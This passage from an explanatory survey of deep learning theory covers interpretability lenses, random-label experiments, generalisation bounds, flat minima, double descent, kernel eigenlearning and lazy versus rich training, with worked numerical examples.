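Each layer holds a long list of numbers, so J is a table with an entry for each pair of positions, one from each list. Averaging over many tokens in 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

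In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the lens picked up "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Only a few such words are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the combinations these words can form. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. They conclude that a model can report and reason with a small set of representations, while much more of its processing runs automatically and is unavailable for either.

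This division might explain why Haiku described the school method. If the estimate and the last-digit lookup belong to the automatic part, the model would have no access to them and would have to give a familiar explanation instead. The 2025 study can't confirm this, because it predates the lens. To test it, one could take a model that makes the same mistake and check whether the J-space contains the steps of the actual calculation, first while the model adds and then while it explains how it added.

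There is still little evidence from outside Anthropic. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from the neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the paper, which is that the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic was still revising its report as they wrote, partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not a fully independent check.

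Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens approximate and incomplete. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. No single token corresponds to a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", so the lens could miss it even if the model could describe it in a sentence.

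## The same network trained on true and on random labels

Describing what a network computes doesn't explain why it answers correctly on inputs outside its training data. The textbook explanation was that a network generalises when its limited size, or a restraint that researchers add to the training, keeps it from memorising its examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on examples that they could only memorise.

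### Learning 50,000 random labels

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in a copy of this set with a random one, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled "truck". They then trained the same kinds of network on both versions, with the same settings.

The table shows results for networks trained without regularisers, techniques such as weight decay that discourage memorisation. With the true labels, all four networks classified 100% of the training photographs correctly.

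| Network | Parameters | True labels: accuracy on new photographs | Random labels: accuracy on training photographs | Random labels: accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

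Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that helped with new photographs. Yet training took only a little longer than with the true labels. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels.

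A larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When trained on the true labels without regularisers, the same network classified 59.8% of new photographs correctly.

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on random labels still learn statistical patterns in the images, which can help the networks if they later train on real labels.

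Fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can give any outputs to n inputs of d numbers each if it has 2n + d weights. The construction places the inputs along a line and uses one neuron for each. For example, this network outputs 1, 0 and 1 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

Each neuron outputs zero for inputs earlier on the line than its own, so it can correct the output at its own input without changing the output at the earlier ones. About 102,000 weights would be enough to fit any labels on the CIFAR-10 training images this way, and the small Inception network has 16 times as many.

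### Why capacity is not the explanation

Capacity is a measure of how many different functions a network can represent, or how many different labellings it can fit. The simplest bound based on it starts with a single function that someone chose before seeing the data. The chance that its error rate on n random examples is more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). If the network can represent |H| functions, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all the functions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

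true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each, so |H| is at most 2 to the power of 52.8 million, and ln |H| is about 36.6 million. With n = 50,000, the square root is about 19. The bound therefore only limits the error rate to at most 1,900%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

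A more refined measure of capacity would not help, for the following reasons:

1. A bound based on capacity alone has to hold for every function the network can represent, whatever the labels.
2. With random labels, training found a function with no errors on the training photographs and about 90% errors on new ones. A valid bound must therefore allow a gap of 90 percentage points.
3. The network and the number of photographs are the same with the true labels, so the bound must allow the same gap.
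4. The actual gap with the true labels is only 14 points, and nothing in the bound accounts for the difference.

The same training procedure reached functions that fit random labels, so the set of functions it can reach is too large to explain the network's accuracy on new photographs, even if that set is a small part of what the network can represent. Regularisers don't explain this accuracy either. They raised the small Inception network's accuracy on new photographs only from 86% to 89%. They mattered more on ImageNet, where they raised accuracy from 60% to 78%, but 60% is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

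None of this contradicts the classical theory. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theory gives conditions under which generalisation is guaranteed, but a network can generalise without that guarantee.

### No free lunch

If the network and the training procedure are the same in both cases, the difference must come from the data. More generally, the no-free-lunch theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on inputs they haven't seen, when averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

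Suppose a method is given three of the four cases of exclusive or and has to predict the answer for (1, 1). The three known cases fit both exclusive or, which gives 0 for (1, 1), and OR, which gives 1. Either prediction will therefore be right for one rule and wrong for the other.

A method can therefore beat guessing only if its inductive bias matches the structure of the data. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network and the MLP with three hidden layers both fit the true and the random labels perfectly, and the MLP has slightly more parameters. But after training on the true labels, Inception gets 86% of new photographs right and the MLP only 52%. Inception is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters all over an image. This suits photographs because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears.

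This explains what it means for a network to suit a task, but not how to measure the degree to which it does. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting the bits needed to describe a trained network, and by examining how its loss changes when its weights change.

### Counting the bits in a trained network

The capacity bound charges a network for every function it could have represented. A bound based on description length charges it only for the function it learned. Someone first fixes a code for writing down functions, without looking at the training data. If the trained network takes C bits in that code, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

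true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that this is easy to apply. One trains a network by any method, compresses it and measures the file size.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) describes a hypothetical ImageNet network with an error rate of 10% in training and 30% on new photographs, compressed to 30 KiB, or 245,760 bits. With n = 1,281,167 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term in the bound is 0.26, so the error rate on new photographs would be at most 36%, close to the true 30%. The compressed networks the paper produced were about ten times larger, and at that size the same formula allows a gap of 82 points between the two error rates.

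Unlike capacity, description length can distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random labels. A random choice among ten labels takes 3.3 bits to write down, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces them all can almost never have a shorter description, because there aren't enough short descriptions to cover all the possible labellings. Putting that length into the formula gives a bound of 107%, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that learns the true labels may have a much shorter description.

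PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") refine this idea by describing a range of good networks instead of one. If many settings of the weights work equally well, the description doesn't have to specify which one to use, which saves bits. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) combined such bounds with strong compression, letting the weights vary only along a small number of random directions and rounding the values to a few levels. On CIFAR-10, this guaranteed an error rate of at most 58.2%, compared with 90% for guessing. The best earlier bound of the same kind was 90.0%.

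Wilson cites a much better figure of 16.6% from the same paper. To get it, Lotfi and colleagues used part of the training data to choose the code, then applied the bound to the rest. But they found that simply testing the network chosen in the first step on the remaining data gives a comparable guarantee. They conclude that the weaker bounds, whose codes don't depend on the data, are more informative about why networks generalise.

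*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds of this kind for language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. The bounds were better for larger models. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues attribute this improvement to losses varying less, and rounding the weights doing less damage, as model size and training data grow together. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models after a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, by compressing only the change in their weights. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies compression to models used as judges.

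The best bounds on a network's error are still much weaker than an ordinary test on held-out data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026). The bounds also often fail to rise and fall with the true error. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, held the network and data fixed and changed only a detail of training, such as the step size. This could change a popular measure based on the sizes of the weights by several orders of magnitude, and even reverse its trend, while the network's error hardly changed. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and CIFAR-10, which differ greatly in difficulty. They also report that both components of the bound by Lotfi and colleagues fail.

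One measure, based on the probability that a network with random weights already fits the training data, did put the three datasets in the right order. This comes close to measuring inductive bias directly, because the probability is high only if the architecture favours functions that suit the data. But Zhang and Louis calculate it with an approximation that leaves out how a network learns features during training. The measure also doesn't depend on the training method, so it can't explain differences that the method causes.

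### Flat minima

If a network's weights can shift a little without raising its loss, a description of the network can give them to fewer digits. Researchers call such a setting of the weights a flat minimum, and have long suspected that networks at flat minima generalise better. Communications of the ACM quotes Tomaso Poggio as saying the aim is to find the minimum "most tolerant to perturbation in parameters or inputs".

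One way to measure flatness uses the curvature λ of the loss in each of its main directions:

effective number of parameters = sum of λ / (λ + α)

Here α is a small constant that sets how large a curvature must be to count. With α = 1 and curvatures of 100, 100, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is about 2, so the data determine only two of the four parameters.

The best evidence linking flat minima to better results on new data comes from training methods. Zhang and Louis cite work in which gradient descent on large batches of examples led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. They also cite a method that looks for flat minima and typically improves accuracy.

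Flatness fails as a measure mainly because the same function can look flat or sharp, depending on how its weights are scaled. A network with a single neuron, y = w₂ ReLU(w₁x), computes the same function with both weights at 1 as with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. But on the input x = 1, adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output from 1 to 1.1 in the first version and from 1 to 2 in the second. Measures that correct for the scale of the weights predict test error more reliably.

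Curvature also can't always be used to tell which solutions generalise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues note that in a linear model with more parameters than examples, every solution that fits the training data perfectly has the same curvature, although some generalise and others don't.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, replaces curvature with volume. Take all the settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ now stands for the learning coefficient. The local learning coefficient counts only settings near the trained weights. Three losses with two weights each show how it works:

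| Loss near the minimum | Region where the loss is below ε | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc with area πε | 1 |
| w₁² | A strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | A cross around both axes | 1/2 |

In an ordinary statistical model, the coefficient is half the number of parameters, and it is lower when some parameters are redundant. In the last row, the volume shows that both weights matter, even though the curvature at the centre is zero in every direction. Rescaling a neuron, as in the example above, does not change the coefficient.

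The theory also links the coefficient to generalisation. For a learner that averages over all plausible settings of the weights, the expected extra loss on new data is about λ/n when n is large. Researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. These estimates agree well with the exact values known for networks without nonlinear functions.

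The argument is weakest in going from this ideal learner to a real network. Gradient descent returns one setting of the weights instead of an average, and the theory describes the limit of infinite data. The estimates for nonlinear networks also depend on how far and how fast the weights wander. A low coefficient is therefore a sign of a simple solution, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network's error will be low.

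### Double descent

Classical theory leads people to expect that as a model grows, its error on new data will follow a U-shaped curve, falling as the model captures more of the pattern and then rising as it starts to fit noise. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues drew attention to cases of double descent, where the error falls a second time once the model is well past the size needed to fit every training example. Wilson traces reports of double descent back to 1989.

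A linear model shows how extra parameters can help. Suppose the only training example has a feature of 0.1 and a target of 1. If the model has one weight, that weight must be 10 to fit the example, so a new input with a feature of 0.2 gives an output of 2. Suppose the model also has a second feature, equal to 1 on both inputs. Many pairs of weights now fit the example, and gradient descent from zero finds the pair closest to zero, about 0.1 and 0.99. The output on the new input is then 1.01, which is better if the change in the first feature was only noise.

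The error peaks where the model has just enough parameters to fit the data, because only one solution then fits. With more parameters, many solutions fit, and the training method tends to find one with small weights. However, small weights are not a reliable sign of a good solution. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues cut a linear model's error on handwritten digits from 1.2% to 0.6% by preprocessing the images, yet the overall size of its weights rose from about 220 to 390.

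### Wilson's argument that nothing here is mysterious

Wilson argues that none of these phenomena is peculiar to neural networks or requires a new theory of generalisation. His main example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the power of x:

loss = error on the data + sum of γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1

Here, wⱼ is the weight on the jth power of x. If the data lie on a line, the polynomial fits a line, because the penalty is larger for higher powers. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise. The polynomial can therefore do what the networks did with true and random labels. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the results on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels, and simple linear models show double descent.

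All of these models can represent almost anything but tend towards simple solutions. Wilson calls this tendency a soft inductive bias, and says that decades-old description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds already explain why it works. He doubts that it comes mainly from gradient descent, because other researchers have found that networks whose weights are drawn at random until the loss is low can generalise about as well as trained ones. He regards some things as distinctive or unexplained, including how networks learn their own features and why larger networks seem to tend towards more compressible solutions.

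Wilson is right that perfect memorisation and good generalisation can coexist without any mystery. But Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a function simple assumes a language for describing it. The function sin(αx) has only one parameter, but varying α lets it fit every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of points. The description-length bound holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives short descriptions to functions most people would call complicated. The bound is tight only when the code suits the data, which is the match that the no-free-lunch theorems require.

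Wilson answers that real data tend to be simple too. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that networks' biases match it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the world that does not follow from the bounds, and it may not hold everywhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

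Even if the claim is true, a general bias toward simplicity isn't enough to predict which function a given network will learn. The two exclusive-or networks at the start of this report are equally small and fit the same data, yet they compute different functions. Anyone can calculate which curve Wilson's polynomial will produce, because the penalty is written into the loss, but nobody has written down the equivalent penalty for a large network. According to Simon and colleagues, researchers who study training now focus less on worst-case guarantees and more on accurately predicting average behaviour, which requires working with the particular architecture and data.

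## Calculating how well a network suits a task

Kernel regression is an older and simpler method than neural networks, and researchers can say exactly which functions it tends to learn. They also have a formula for its expected error on new data. A very wide network can behave like kernel regression, so researchers can use the same formula to calculate how well such a network suits a task.

### Kernel regression

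A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input x by adding up its similarities to the n training inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

In the simplest version, the coefficients make f match every training label. Suppose two training inputs each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, and their labels are 1 and −1. The coefficients 2 and −2 reproduce both labels. A new input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to these two then gets an output of 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. Other versions add a ridge penalty, which makes the function smoother but its fit to the training labels less exact.

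### How a wide network becomes a kernel

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the output with respect to that weight. For two inputs, the neural tangent kernel multiplies their slopes for each weight and adds up the products:

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights w of (slope of f(x) in w) × (slope of f(x′) in w)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In the network y = w₂ ReLU(w₁x) with both weights at 1, the slope of the output with respect to each weight is x for any positive input x, so K(1, 3) = 1 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 6. Suppose the output for x = 3 is too low by 1. A step of size 0.01 raises each weight by 0.01 × 1 × 3 = 0.03. The kernel predicts that the output for x = 1 will rise by 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, and the actual rise is 0.0609. The two differ slightly because the slopes change as the weights change.

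In a very wide network, this discrepancy can almost vanish. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of m neurons and divides the total by √m. With 10,000 neurons, the output changes by 1 if each contribution changes by 0.01. The weights and slopes therefore hardly change. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Hongler and Gabriel, 2018) proved that the kernel stays fixed throughout training as the layers become infinitely wide. Training such a network on squared error in small steps then amounts to kernel regression. This also makes the training problem convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains.

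### Eigenmodes and eigenvalues

Any function that a kernel can learn is a sum of patterns called eigenmodes, much as any vibration of a guitar string is a sum of pure tones. To check whether a pattern is an eigenmode, we replace its value at each input with an average of its values at all inputs, each multiplied by the similarity between the two inputs. An eigenmode keeps its shape and changes only in size. The factor by which it changes is its eigenvalue, λ.

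For example, each of four points on a ring might have a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.4 to each of its two neighbours and 0 to the opposite point.

| Pattern around the ring | After averaging | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0.25, 0, −0.25, 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0.25, 0, −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.05 |

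Smooth patterns have larger eigenvalues because neighbouring values reinforce one another. In the alternating pattern they nearly cancel.

The eigenvalues determine which functions the method prefers. Among all functions that fit the training data, kernel regression without a ridge penalty picks the one that minimises

c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + c₃²/λ₃ + …

where cᵢ is the amount of mode i in the function. On the ring, one unit of the alternating pattern costs 20, and one unit of the constant pattern costs about 2.2. This is the counterpart of the penalty that Wilson put on his polynomial, except that here it follows from the kernel and the inputs.

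### A fixed supply of learnability

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the expected error using methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a simpler way to write the result. Without a ridge penalty, the calculation has three steps:

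1. Find the positive number κ for which n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
2. Calculate the learnability of each mode, Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
3. Expected error = [n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)] × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²].

The sums run over all modes, and n is the number of training examples. The target is the function the model should learn, and vᵢ is the amount of mode i in it. The labels contain random noise with variance σ². The number κ acts as a soft threshold that falls as n grows. Modes with eigenvalues far above κ have a learnability near 1, and those far below it have a learnability near 0. On average, the learned function contains the fraction Lᵢ of the target's mode i, so (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² is the squared error from the missing part. The factor in front of the bracket measures overfitting. A ridge penalty δ adds δ/κ to the right-hand side of the equation in step 1, which raises κ and lowers every learnability.

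The two papers give the same formula in different symbols, except for one convention. Simon, Dickens and colleagues include noise in the test labels, while Canatar and colleagues measure the error against noise-free labels, which makes it smaller by σ².

Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that the learnabilities in step 1 add up to exactly n for every kernel. With 20 examples they total 20, so a kernel that gives more to one mode has less for the others. This is a sharper form of the no-free-lunch theorem. The formula for the error is less firmly established, because its derivation replaces the modes with independent Gaussian variables. Canatar and colleagues assume a very large number of examples in their derivation, though the formula matched their experiments even with only a few.

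Suppose a kernel has 10 strong modes with λ = 1 and 1,000 weak modes with λ = 0.001, and the labels contain no noise. With n = 20, the equation for κ is

20 = 10/(1 + κ) + 1,000 × 0.001/(0.001 + κ)

The solution is κ ≈ 0.091. Each strong mode then has a learnability of 0.916 and each weak one 0.0108, so the strong modes receive 9.2 of the 20 units and the weak ones share 10.8. The overfitting factor is 20/(20 − 8.51), or about 1.74. For a target of unit size (the vᵢ² add up to 1), the errors are:

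- 1.74 × (1 − 0.916)² ≈ 0.012 if the target consists of strong modes
- 1.74 × (1 − 0.0108)² ≈ 1.70 if it consists of weak modes

The same calculation with other numbers of examples gives:

| Examples | Learnability of a strong mode | Learnability of a weak mode | Error on a strong target | Error on a weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
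| 200 | 0.996 | 0.19 | 0.00002 | 0.85 |

The model's error of 1.70 is worse than the error of 1 it would get by always answering zero. About 0.98 of it comes from the part of the target that the model fails to learn. The other 0.73 arises because the model still has to match all 20 labels, and it does so mostly with strong modes that aren't in the target.

The overfitting factor also explains the peak in double descent. With only ten equal modes, the factor for n examples is 1/(1 − n/10), which is 2 for five examples, 10 for nine, and infinite for ten. Adding the thousand weak modes reduces it to 2.15 at ten examples because they take up some of the learnability. A ridge penalty has a similar effect.

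### Task-model alignment

The example shows that whether a model suits a task depends on how the target is divided among the modes. Canatar and colleagues measure this with the cumulative power, the share of the target that lies in the k modes with the largest eigenvalues:

C(k) = (v₁² + … + vₖ²) / (v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + …)

Task-model alignment is the match between the target and the leading modes. In the case with 20 training examples, a target with 90% of its power in the strong modes has an error of 0.18, and one with 50% has an error of 0.86. More generally, if one target has a higher C(k) than another at every k, the first target will have a lower error relative to its size for any number of noise-free examples.

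Cumulative power C(k) alone can rank two tasks for one kernel. Comparing two kernels on the same task also requires their eigenvalues, because C(k) doesn't measure how much larger the eigenvalues of the strong modes are than those of the weak ones.

### Tests on photographs and digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, using the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. They compared two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were very similar for both tasks, but C(k) rose faster for 0s and 1s. As the formula predicted, the error on that task fell faster as the number of examples grew. With another kernel, the formula matched the measured errors on both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. When the researchers added noise to the labels, the error rose to a peak before falling, again as predicted.

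Using the formula this way requires computing the eigenmodes from the images and knowing how the true labels divide among them. Anyone with enough labelled images to do this could measure the error directly by setting some aside for testing. The formula is useful instead for explaining the error, which it traces to particular modes.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed the need to compute the eigenmodes. Their method covers kernels that don't change when all the inputs are rotated together, which include the neural tangent kernels of ordinary layered networks. It predicts the modes from the data's covariance, which gives the directions in which the images vary most and the variance γ along each. The predicted modes are polynomials in an image's coordinates along those directions. If z₁ is the coordinate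 along the direction of greatest variance, scaled to have a variance of 1, the simplest modes in that direction are z₁ and (z₁² − 1)/√2.

The predicted eigenvalue of a mode is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, multiplied by a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree. If these constants are all 1 and the two widest directions have variances of 0.1 and 0.01, the predictions are:

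| Leading term of the mode | Predicted eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.1 |
| z₂ | 0.01 |
| z₁² | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |

The kernel therefore learns straight-line trends along the widest direction first. Karkada and colleagues broke the target down into these polynomials, put the results into the error formula and accurately predicted how the error would fall with more examples on CIFAR-5m (a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. For artificial targets, they could also predict how many examples the model needed to reach a given error. For real tasks, the "data statistics" have to include the labels, because the covariance of the images doesn't identify which ones show a cat.

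The method assumes that the data are roughly Gaussian, that the kernel's constants fall quickly enough as the degree rises, and, for some kernels, that the data vary in many directions. It worked less well on handwritten digits and tabular data than on complex photographs, because the simpler data looked less Gaussian. Karkada and colleagues proved their description of the modes only for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. For photographs, the description is an approximation supported by experiments.

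### Lazy and rich training

The theory fails for most networks in practical use because their kernels don't stay fixed. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared real networks with their neural tangent kernels as the amount of training data grew. In realistic settings, the networks' errors fell at a faster rate than the kernels' errors. This difference matters more as the data grow. If one model's error falls as 1/√n and another's as 1/n^¼, halving the error takes 4 times as much data for the first and 16 times as much for the second. The networks' kernels also kept changing through most of training. Training a network on a fixed number of examples before freezing its kernel didn't close the gap.

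Researchers call training lazy if the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around its starting weights. They call it rich if the network learns features. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of feature learning, but at a minimum the hidden activations for a given input must change during training.

Which of the two occurs depends on how the output is scaled, not only on width. If the total in the wide network above is divided by m instead of √m, each of the 10,000 neurons must change its contribution by 1, not 0.01, to change the output by 1. That change is so large that the network has to reshape its neurons, however wide it is. Conversely, *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that multiplying the output by a large factor can make essentially any model lazy, provided its output starts near zero.

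Simon and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the prospects for a theory of deep learning, reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output is multiplied by a small number, its neurons grow and turn until they cluster around the directions of the three neurons. When the multiplier is large, the loss also falls, but the neurons barely move. Someone who inspected the weights would find the structure of the task only in the first case.

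The conservation of learnability helps to explain why feature learning lets networks learn from fewer examples. Suppose the inputs lie evenly on a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, and the target is a quadratic function of the position along a single direction. A kernel that treats all directions alike has about 500,000 quadratic modes with the same eigenvalue, so with 50,000 examples each mode can have a learnability of at most 0.1. The error is at least (1 − L)², where L is the learnability, so here it is at least 0.81. A network that finds the relevant direction can ignore the other 999, and theorists have proved that networks need fewer examples than kernels for many targets of this kind.

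The lazy theory still has uses. According to Simon and colleagues, recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning a language model may come close to lazy training. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks in the rich regime to learn one polynomial at a time. Training time grew roughly as 1/√λ, where λ is the polynomial's kernel eigenvalue, so a polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn. The kernel thus predicted the order in which the networks learned simple targets, even though it changed during training. But this prediction doesn't give the networks' error on a natural task.

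### Solvable models that learn features

A theory of rich training needs models that are simple enough to solve but whose features still change during training. The best-studied are deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Their output depends on products of weights, so training is still nonlinear.

The smallest deep linear network is y = w₂w₁x. Its weights start small, and the gradient for each weight depends on the other. Suppose one such network must learn a slope of 3 and another a slope of 1, and the product of the weights starts at 0.001 in both. When the first product is halfway to its target, at 1.5, the second has reached only 0.014. Networks with one weight each would reach the halfway point at the same time. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger deep linear networks also learn the strongest patterns in their data first, often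 with long plateaus in between.

Other solvable models, including the theories of modular addition, have nonlinear neurons but restrict the task. Some assume Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on only a few directions, and others use neurons that square their input. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no framework unifies these models, and that nothing as general as the error formula for kernels exists for networks that learn features.

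### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is nevertheless emerging, and propose calling it learning mechanics. It would study how the weights change during training, much as mechanics in physics studies how a system moves. It would mainly predict averages and other coarse quantities.

Simon and colleagues cite solvable models as part of their evidence, along with infinitely large networks, which are often easier to analyse than finite ones. Many theorists believe that real networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues say this view would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that could not be obtained in any other way.

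Two regularities in measurements provide further evidence. A network's test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, parameters and computation. And when training uses all the examples at every step, sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights, typically rises to 2 divided by the step size and then stays near that value. This is partly because, on a loss with curvature s, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 gives −0.5, so the weights overshoot but settle, while a curvature of 25 gives −1.5, so each overshoot is larger than the last. In real networks, the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions before they can diverge. Researchers can explain why sharpness stays near this value but not, in realistic networks, why it rises in the first place.

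Theory has also made some training settings easier to choose. The best step size usually changes with a network's width. A scheme called the maximal update parameterization, which comes from the analysis of infinitely wide networks in the rich regime, rescales the settings according to width so that the best step size stays almost constant. Engineers can then tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one.

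Finally, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and separately trained networks often develop similar representations. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a particular system matter less than what systems have in common.

### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They argue that deep learning's practical success is recent, that there are now many more phenomena to explain and more people working on them, and that other sciences also took decades. They concede that today's theories cover systems far simpler than language models, and they expect closing that gap to take considerable time. But they point out that some partial theories, such as the one for step sizes, already apply to large models.

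Others object that a model's behaviour is what matters, or that AI systems will understand themselves before people do. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology and the study of behaviour to psychology, and think all three are necessary. They expect people to work with AI on the theory, and argue that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can read.

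In *Quick Paper Review*, a critical post about their paper, the reviewer accepts that there may be a theory of some aspects of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. The reviewer says that most of the work explains results that were already known, except for the scaling of training settings, which engineers could also have found by experiment or from toy models. Deep learning engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with language models.

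This criticism is fair about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the theory is impossible. The kernel results already predict errors on real photographs rather than just explaining them afterwards. But they apply to a model whose features never change, and a comparable test for rich training is still to come. A good test would be to predict the exponents in the scaling laws before training a network. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic post by a researcher in the area, explains that the problem is appealing because a single number would have to reflect the data, the architecture and the training method together.

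The largest gap may be in the theory of data. One reader of the critical post argued that the missing explanation probably lies in the data, because sophisticated theories of training have had so little success with language models. The reviewer replied that the data can't be the whole explanation, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues think theories of both training and data are necessary. For some kernels, a covariance and a list of polynomial coefficients are enough to describe a set of photographs, but nobody has a comparable summary of text for a language model. The sympathetic researcher has not yet found a satisfying theory of data and considers models in which only a few directions matter the closest attempt.

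### What an average leaves out

Even a successful learning mechanics would not show which algorithm a particular network uses. *Quick Paper Review* states that "there is no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". The error formula for kernels shows why, because it averages over all possible training sets of a given size and so describes what typically happens rather than the function that one training run produced. A similar theory for recurrent networks might predict that one with 432 parameters will find the second-largest number about 95% of the time, without showing whether it keeps a running maximum.

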